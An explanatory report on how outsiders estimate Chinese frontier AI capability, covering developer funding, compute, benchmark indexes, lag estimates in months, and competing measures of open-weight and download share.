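# Tracking China's frontier AI capability through open-weight share, release pace and chip export enforcement

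## What is being tracked, and why outsiders rely on indirect signs

Chinese companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence models in the world. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to write, reason and produce computer code. The best of them trail the best American ones by a matter of months. Governments, investors and rival companies want to know how capable the strongest Chinese models are and whether they are moving closer to or further from the frontier, meaning the highest capability any publicly available model has shown. They also want to know what sustains the Chinese developers, above all whether those developers can get enough computing power to keep going.

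Nobody outside the companies can answer these questions directly. AI developers everywhere guard their training methods as trade secrets, and a Chinese lab that holds chips US law forbids it to buy has a further reason to keep quiet about its hardware. Observers therefore infer the answers from which models the companies give away and which they keep, how often new models appear and how much better each one is, and what US investigators find when enforcing chip export controls.

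### The developers and who pays for them

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the Chinese developer best known abroad. For its first years it was funded by the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and it first took outside money in June 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share of that round, and that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers. A second round in October was worth CNY105.5 billion (about $16 billion). According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, which cited foreign media, technology companies supplied 41.9% of it, state capital 27% and venture capital 26.5%.

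Moonshot AI, which the researcher Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Tencent was one of its earliest backers (Deng, *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips*, 2026). China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, IDG Capital, the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile among its other investors, and puts the total raised at more than $5.5 billion.

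Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a spinoff of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It now gets funding from public shareholders, having listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. MiniMax, whose models carry the company's name, also listed there and raised $619 million, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The remaining two developers belong to much larger businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models and runs them in its own data centers. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, pays for its Doubao models out of its existing revenue.

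The field is wider than these six, and tracking only the familiar names risks missing the next DeepSeek. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models openly and warned that the set of leading models could change within months. In October 2026, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three more entrants from other parts of the tech industry, comparing them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models from scratch.

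Money does not look like the main constraint on the leading start-ups. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in the summer of 2026 and raised $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars, equal to US$35 billion). DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round because of investor demand. But Chinese companies appear to spend much less on data centers than American ones. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. A separate estimate, from Bank of America, put China's annual figure at $98 billion, so even this fairly public quantity is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

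### Weights, training and running a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights contain what the model has learned, so a company that publishes them has released a working model, usually without the training data or training code. This is called an open-weight model. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through an app or a paid interface. Outside observers with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, test it and count its parameters, whether or not the developer cooperates.

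Training sets the weights. The program predicts the next token in a text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Luong puts its training at 1.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

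Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware, performs at most about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, and a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need roughly 1,200 years to train Qwen3-Max, and ten thousand working together would need about six weeks. The American company xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations for its Grok 4 model in the same year, 33 times as many, which would have taken the same ten thousand chips about four years. Slower chips can also do the work, but a laboratory then needs more of them, with more electricity and more connections between them. Some hardware inevitably fails when thousands of chips run together for weeks, so engineers must also build in enough redundancy that one fault does not ruin the run.

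Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, leaves its weights unchanged. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular model answers many people at once, and its weights have to stay in the chips' memory the whole time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy would occupy 35 chips. Many Chinese developers greatly reduce the computation with a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, though the full set of weights still had to be stored.

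A company can also be short of chips after it has trained a strong model. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity, China Money Network reported, and the company was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model in return for a share of the revenue. Chips that are serving customers can't be used to train the next model. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, such limits affect what companies choose to build: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on a single flagship (their most capable model), while Alibaba, which has its own cloud, can maintain a family of models in different sizes.

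### Why laws and filings are a poor guide

Laws, company filings and new regulations are weak evidence of capability, although being dated and official makes them attractive. They tend to come late, and they mostly record what somebody permits or intends.

DeepSeek's second funding round is a small example of why outsiders rely on indirect signs. The press reported the amount and the valuation on October 30, 2026. Three weeks later, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported on the newly updated company registration records. The records named the investors and gave their joint stake as 17.3%, but omitted the sum raised. The only amount they included was the registered capital of CNY19.9 million (about $3 million), which is unrelated to the scale of the business. A reader of the records could work out the sum only by applying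 the stake to the valuation already in the press, which gives about CNY106 billion. Even a complete filing would not have shown what DeepSeek's next model could do.

Government measures have the same weakness. On January 16, 2025, the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from providing it with controlled goods without a licence. Seventeen months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked second on the Code Arena leaderboard for front-end web development, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic, as Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*. Nobody could have predicted that ranking from the listing, though one leaderboard for one kind of programming is thin evidence of general ability, and Z.ai might have done better still had it never been listed.

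The larger case is DeepSeek's R1 model, which in January 2025 came close enough to the frontier to shock investors around the world. Someone tracking only export rules might reasonably have expected Chinese developers to fall steadily further behind, because in October 2022 the United States had restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. There were warning signs in DeepSeek's models and technical papers. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that keen analysts had been following the company's early work and that AI scientists already knew some of its methods, while the wider American discussion missed it altogether.

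Share prices react faster than any filing, but they measure investors' expectations rather than model capability. Z.ai's shares began trading at HKD116.20 and rose about 25-fold in six months, to HKD2,980 on June 26, 2026. By September 17 they had fallen by three quarters to HKD740, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast*. Nothing suggests that the capability of the company's models rose and fell to the same degree.

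Formal events are useful as context. A new export rule changes which chips a laboratory can legally buy, and a stock market listing can raise money for more chips, but the effect on capability has to be judged from other evidence.

### From chips to released models

Each public sign shows one stage in the development and release of AI models. A company needs chips and data to train models, which at first only its own staff can use. It then releases some of them to the public, and releases the weights for some of those.

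| Link in the chain | Public sign | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data allow training | US enforcement of chip export controls | Chips that investigators never find; most rented computing power; the training data |
| Training yields internal models | None | The size and number of training runs, the failures, the strongest model in the building |
| The company releases some models | The pace of releases and the capability gained with each | Models the company holds back, and for how long |
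| The company publishes some models' weights | The open-weight share of its releases | Often, the reasons for the choice |

Model releases and chip seizures provide evidence about different times. A model released today reflects chips its developer obtained months or years ago, whereas a shipment that customs officers stop today would have been used for future models. Both signs also tend to give only a minimum. A company may have a stronger model than the best one it has released, and smugglers may have moved more chips than prosecutors can document. The main difficulty is estimating how far the true levels exceed these minimums.

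Different causes can also produce the same visible result. When K3 appeared, its performance approached that of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official accused Moonshot of training it on restricted Nvidia chips and of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If restricted chips explain K3, the export controls are failing to stop some of them, and Moonshot's progress depends on that continuing. If distillation explains it, part of the capability came from American models, and Moonshot may find it easier to follow those models than to overtake them. A third possibility is that its engineers got more out of the chips they had; Luong, and Meinhardt and colleagues, both credit Chinese laboratories with efficient design. These causes can also combine. Testing K3,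 however thoroughly, can show how good it is but not which explanation is right, and a forecast of Moonshot's next model depends heavily on the answer.

### Who uses these assessments

Legislators and officials use these indirect signs to decide whether export controls work and what to do next. Luong, for instance, argues to a congressional audience that controls on training chips may work as intended and still leave China free to build an advantage from the data its factories generate. Investors also use these signs, and sometimes react quickly. R1 caused Nvidia's one-day loss in market value, the largest in US stock market history, and K3's debut set off another sell-off in technology shares.

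Underestimating Chinese capability invites another surprise like R1 and lets officials believe that the export controls are working when they may not be. Overestimating it can lead a government to give up controls that were slowing Chinese laboratories, or push American developers to skimp on safety testing because they think a rival is close behind. Even an accurate estimate does not settle the policy. A small gap can be used to argue for tightening the controls, because China is catching up, or for dropping them, because they have failed to prevent it. Choosing between these arguments requires knowing why the gap is small, which depends on the links in the chain that outsiders see least clearly.

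## How far behind Chinese models are, measured in months

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models about one to ten months behind. The analysts largely agree on which models came out and when, but they disagree on which tests to count and how to judge when one model has caught up with another. Either choice can shift the estimate by months.

### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or programming jobs. No single benchmark stays useful for comparing models for long. Leading models now score close to 100% on many of the older ones, and the newer ones are so hard that models from 2023 would have scored almost nothing. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the history into eras, each with its own benchmarks.

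The research group Epoch AI instead combines the scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from the marking of exams, and the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a plain account of it. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

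expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared this way even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be compared.

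The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores other models relative to them. The scale has no maximum and no meaningful zero, so only differences between scores can be interpreted. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can have a low ECI but be very good in its own field.

A model's score can change as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the data Epoch used to compare the two countries and 146.5 in the September 2026 data, though the model had not changed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, calculated by scaling01 in the days after its announcement, which later rose to 157.3. A difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability.

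### Points behind and months behind

There are two ways to state a gap. One is the difference in points between the best US and the best Chinese score on a given day. The other is the lag, which takes a level of capability s and compares the dates on which each country first reached it:

L(s) = t_China(s) − t_US(s)

Kimi K3, for example, was 4.4 months behind the US. It has 157.3 in the scores Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026. The first US model at or above that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6, which OpenAI released on March 5, 133 days before Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. The best public model on the day K3 appeared was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.5, about five points ahead of K3.

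The same calculation works for every model that set a new Chinese record in the first eight months of 2026:

| Chinese model | ECI | Points behind that day | First US model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 27) | 148.2 | 6.9 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 31) | 149.4 | 9.2 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 (April 7) | 150.9 | 7.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 4.6 |
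| Kimi K2.6 (April 20) | 151.0 | 7.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (May 19) | 153.6 | 8.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 11, 2025) | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 (July 16) | 157.3 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5, 2026) | 4.4 |

A small gain in score can change the measured lag sharply. GLM-5.1 came out a week after Qwen 3.6 Plus and scored 1.5 points higher, and the lag fell by more than three months. The US frontier rises in steps, and the extra points took GLM-5.1 past one of them, so the drop overstates how much progress Chinese developers made that week. To smooth out these jumps, scaling01 fits a trend line to each country's record-setting models and measures the distance between the lines, which gives a lag of 6.1 months for K3.

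The lag also grows by a day every day until a Chinese model sets a new record. By July 15 the best Chinese score was still Qwen3.7-Max's, and the lag had grown from 5.2 months to 7.1. The next day it dropped to 4.4. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a lower figure than averaging over all days.

Uncertainty in the scores also makes the lag imprecise, even for a well-tested model on a single index. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the US scores are held fixed, the bottom of that range would put K3 level with a model from December 2025 and the top would put it just short of one from April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months.

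### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI compared the best US and Chinese models day by day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Every model at the frontier during that period was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest at the start, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

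In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight with proprietary models between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Since nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight at the time, people often quote the lag as a Chinese figure too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months using different data, the length of tasks that models can complete.

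The two halves of Epoch's finding do not seem to fit together. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, eight points should take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

and Epoch reports four.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times and refits the index each time. An open-weight model counts as level with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of these refits, so a model that is probably worse can easily pass. Epoch notes that the lag would be six months if the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher. The lenient rule shortens the lag by two months, or a little over two points at the usual pace. The points gap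 includes no such allowance because it is just one score subtracted from the other.

The last month or so of the difference comes from the pace of frontier progress. Fourteen points a year is an average over nearly two years, but the frontier rose faster in the period relevant here. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it gained 11.7 points in 259 days, or 16.5 a year. At that rate, gaining eight points takes 5.8 months, which agrees with the strict version of Epoch's lag.

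"Four months" therefore means that open-weight models were statistically hard to tell apart from the frontier of four months earlier. Most readers want to know how long ago the leaders were this good, and six months is the better answer for early 2026. Epoch's previous figure in *Open weights vs closed weights models*, three months for 2023 to October 2025, is less than half its US-China average for almost the same years. This is partly because Epoch used the same lenient standard, and partly because some of the best early open-weight models were American, notably Meta's Llama series.

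The gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier rose by only about six points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of about eight points.

### The position in late 2026

K3 has the highest Chinese score in Epoch's September data, an ECI of 157.3. The frontier passed that level on March 5, so by early December K3 was nine months behind. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, which is 16.7 points above K3. Dividing that gap by the long-run trend of 14 points a year gives a lag of more than 14 months, a large overestimate, because US models improved by about 23 points a year after March.

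Even nine months is an upper bound, because it compares a Chinese model from July with an American one from November. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a proper update has to use a different index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the other 29 days passed between then and December 3.

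By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier on this index when its weights came out in January 2025, and the later K3 was 95 days behind at its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3. The comparison excludes Chinese models whose weights are private.

K3.1 Pro also offers a rough check on a forecast of how long Chinese models will need to reach today's frontier, as distinct from the lag, which is the time since the leaders were where Chinese models are now. In July, scaling01 projected from the ECI trends that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview by about December 23, 8.6 months after Anthropic showed that model to selected partners on April 7. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 regards as roughly equal to Mythos Preview,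 by November 4 at the latest, just under seven months after April 7. If ECI scores eventually show the same result, Chinese progress in the second half of 2026 was faster than the trend lines suggested.

### The choice of tasks

The clearest evidence that the estimated lag depends on the tasks tested is again in scaling01's article, which applies the same method to K3 on two indexes. Compared with the US models just above and just below it, K3 is 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI and 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate measure from Raschka's. Trend lines give lags of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

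Artificial Analysis chooses and weights its tests by hand, and 58% of the weight goes to agents (models that carry out multi-step jobs) and short coding problems. K3 is very good at those, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement were skewed even further in the same direction. Of the 35 listed, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested serious mathematics, long documents or cybersecurity. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

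An index of everyday usefulness is reasonable to build, and scaling01 recommends reading the Intelligence Index as one. For tracking the frontier, the ECI has the advantage that nobody picks its weights, though it still depends on which benchmarks exist and which models people have run on them.

The estimate of the gap most favorable to China comes from votes on Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the US-China gap as "effectively closed", citing Arena scores of 1,503 for the top US model and 1,464 for the top Chinese one, a difference of 2.7%.

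That percentage has no meaning. Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players predicts anything. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the percentage gap would be 8.4%, but the American model would still win 56% of the time.

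Winning 56 votes in 100 is a slim lead, and it is fair to call the two models close on ordinary requests. The vote share can hide a large gap on hard problems, because when both models can handle a request, voters are choosing between two good answers and the result will be near 50%. Arena's rankings also differ by task. GLM-5.2, which came second for front-end coding in June, was 25th for text according to Smol AI's *A big day for Chinese open source*. Converting any of these rankings into a lag in months also requires the date when a US model first reached the same rating.

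### Public and private tests

Once a benchmark's questions are online, they can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A developer can also train a model on similar tasks without copying any questions. Either way, the model's score rises more than its ability. Private benchmarks are harder to game because their owners keep the questions secret.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML coding benchmark, measured the lag on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first proprietary model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds in September 2024 and R1 reached the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From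 about 110 such measurements, the team estimated that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference from July 2024 onward.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The team also notes that OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, and that proprietary models are tested on ARC-AGI, another benchmark, through their developers' own systems. Any leak of these questions would favor the American models. Because few benchmarks cover every model, the team also had to decide which missing results mattered. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial judgments, and the team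 overruled some of them.

The team also found that the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the reverse on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the lag shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. At least up to the middle of 2026, whether the gap is growing or shrinking depends on the tests used.

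The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier, with performance close to GPT-5's (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results were about equal to those of US models released two months earlier.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a faulty host is unlikely to explain the gap. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It calculated the combined score using a simpler form of item response theory, in which each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28, against 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro had an even chance of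 solving a task, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 12 to 1.

V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, scoring 74% to Opus's 79%. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, it scored 44% to Opus's 60%. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell similarly, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. CAISI's results show that the tests DeepSeek chose overstate V4 Pro's ability, but not that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

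CAISI also chose to give equal weight to five fields, including cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did poorly, and it estimated the cybersecurity score from part of the test. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench. CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, which has an interest in the result. Epoch has no such role, so its ECI is a useful cross-check, and it is consistent with CAISI's result. V4 Pro's ECI of 149.2 is just below GPT-5's, which puts it 8.5 months behind.

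Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 1.8 points higher than V4 Pro on that index and lagged by only five months. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, not the most capable Chinese model overall, so it does not follow that China is eight months behind.

There is less evidence on K3. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published preliminary cybersecurity results, and CAISI reported that K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but it did much worse than the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved breaking into the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3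 never gained full control, while the best US models did so on 20. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the agencies could run only some of their tests on K3, and that they switched off US model safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. These results cover only cybersecurity, which the agencies chose because it is dangerous, not because it represents general ability.

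Chinese models do well on some private tests. On AA-Briefcase, a fully private benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported a score of 1,543 for K3, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1,574. Newer results are mixed. On sudo L7, a test of engineering judgment by the data-labelling company Surge AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 16.7% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 32.2%, although the two are level on Raschka's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 16.1%, about the same as Kimi. The test has only 60 tasks, so luck could move any of these scores by around ten points.

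The private tests suggest that a lag of two or three months probably understates the gap in general capability. The 17-benchmark analysis suggests roughly doubling a public-test figure, which would put K3.1 Pro about six months behind on December 3. That is a guess based on an older ratio, and the AA-Briefcase results suggest the ratio may have shrunk.

### What the scores cost

Most of these comparisons leave out how much computing each model used to get its score. A model can often score higher by writing out more reasoning before it answers, which takes more computing, so two models with equal scores may differ greatly in efficiency.

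K3, the Chinese model closest to the frontier in mid-2026, had lost most of the price advantage of its predecessors. On the Intelligence Index, it cost $0.94 per task, compared with about $0.04 for V4 Pro, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took almost an hour per task.

CAISI made a fairer price comparison by matching V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The saving is modest, and much smaller than when V4 Pro is compared with the most expensive American model. Prices are also an imperfect guide to the computing used, because a developer can sell at a loss or add a large margin.

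### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every figure so far compares released models, and a company's best one may still be in-house. If US developers hold a model back for d_US months on average and Chinese developers for d_China months, the lag between the laboratories themselves is

L_internal = L_public + d_US − d_China

Release delays don't affect the measured lag if they are equally long in both countries. But if American companies wait three months to release a model and Chinese companies wait one, the true lag is two months longer than the lag between public releases. Epoch lists unreleased American models as a reason its estimate may be too low, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

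Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff had access to it on February 24, 2026, six weeks before partners saw it. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, above K3's. Counting it from February 24 would lengthen K3's lag by only nine days, from 133 to 142, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro soon afterward. It would change the points gap more. The best model on public sale in late February scored 156.2, so public scores understated the American lead by nearly five points, assuming the February version of Mythos Preview was as good as the later one.

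There is no similar record for any Chinese laboratory. Moonshot or Alibaba may have models well ahead of anything they have released, or they may publish each one almost as soon as it is ready, and the public lag would be the same in either case.

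## How to count the open-weight share

Observers sum up the openness of Chinese models in one percentage, the "open-weight share", but they use the phrase for several quantities. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, attributes 41% of its downloads to Chinese models. Two other analyses of the site's data imply 17% and 56%, and all three are reasonable counts, but of different things.

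Some versions of the open-weight share measure supply, which is the percentage of Chinese developers' released models that have public weights. The rest measure use, which is the percentage of the open models people download, adapt or run that are Chinese. A country whose developers published the weights of every model would score 100% on supply even if nobody used the models.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Usual source |
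|---|---|---|---|
| Release share | Chinese releases with public weights | All Chinese releases | Developers' announcements |
| Flagship share | Chinese flagships with public weights | All Chinese flagships | Developers' announcements |
| Download share | Downloads of Chinese open models | Downloads of all open models | Hugging Face |
| Derivative share | New models adapted from Chinese open models | New models adapted from any open model | Tags on Hugging Face |
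| Token share | Tokens that Chinese models handle | Tokens that all models, or all open models, handle | OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access |
| Server share | Exposed servers that hold a Chinese model | All exposed servers in a scan | Internet scans |

### Releases and flagships

Luong concludes that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, but this counts laboratories rather than models, so a laboratory that releases one small model and keeps ten others private still qualifies. Hugging Face (2026) writes in its Spring 2026 report that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many as before. But the report doesn't count the models these companies kept private, so it doesn't give the share they released.

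Counting releases also favors companies that publish models in many sizes over laboratories that publish one enormous model. Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone contains 66 models, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models.

The two supply measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, five laboratories have released twenty models in total, including one flagship each.

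| Laboratory | Releases | Open-weight releases | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | Proprietary |
| B | 5 | 4 | Proprietary |
| C | 3 | 3 | Open-weight |
| D | 2 | 2 | Open-weight |
| E | 2 | 0 | Proprietary |
| Total | 20 | 16 (80%) | 2 of 5 open-weight (40%) |

A and B give away their smaller models and sell access to their best ones. Suppose A's flagship had been open until last month. Closing it would have cut the flagship share from 60% to 40%, but the release share only from 85% to 80%. If A then published ten more small open models, the release share would rise to 87% (26 of 30), and the flagship share would stay at 40%.

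The flagship share is the relevant one for capability. It shows how much of the top of the field outsiders can run and test for themselves, though not how good the models are. It also shows whether the lag of open-weight models is a fair substitute for the lag of Chinese models in general. If A had the best model in the country and withheld its weights, the open-weight lag would grow even though no laboratory had slowed down. The release share better reflects publishing habits. Usage counts are better evidence of influence, meaning how far people elsewhere build on Chinese models.

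### Why download shares run from 17% to 56%

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests one of a model's designated files. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that this avoids counting a single download several times when a model's weights fill several files. The same user can still be counted many times, and *Publisher Analytics* states that the download figures Hugging Face gives publishers are not unique by user. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches the model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds only one.

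The 41% in the Spring report covers the previous year. The matching American figure, 36.5%, comes second-hand from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which summarizes the report and gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found much lower shares of 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States for August 2024 to August 2025. Hugging Face's internal logs let them count at most one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads and counted only models less than a year old, because software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses. They give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download a small, outdated model from Meta.

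A simpler reason for the low percentages is that downloads of a repackaged model are credited to whoever repackaged it, not to its original developer. Longpre and colleagues attributed 33.8% of downloads to individuals with no known affiliation and another 23.8% to international or online groups, and many of these uploaders repackage other developers' models. The community account of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, had 16.4% of all downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. A download of LM Studio's copy of a Qwen model doesn't count toward China's 17.1%.

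Leaving out downloads with no country attached gives China a 40% share and the United States 37%, almost the same as in the Spring report. Hugging Face doesn't say how it treated those downloads, but excluding them would account for its figures.

Repeat downloads probably explain most of the remaining spread. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduced a table from the same project. The table gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9% for 2025. It totals about 6.1 billion downloads in one year, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion in five years, so it evidently includes repeat downloads. Lambert and Brand also include repeat downloads, and they track only models from known organizations.

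| Count | Repeat downloads | China, as published | China, of downloads with a country | US, of downloads with a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Mostly removed | 17.1% | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face, Spring 2026 | Not stated | 41% | Probably 41% | Probably 36.5% |
| Table in The Decoder | Included | 44.2% | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | Included | 1.15 of 2.04 billion | 56% | 35% |

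The close matches are partly luck, since the periods differ and Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other models that don't produce text. Still, China's lead over the United States is about 10% in the counts at the top of the table and about 60% in those at the bottom. Automated systems seem to fetch Chinese models more often than people do.

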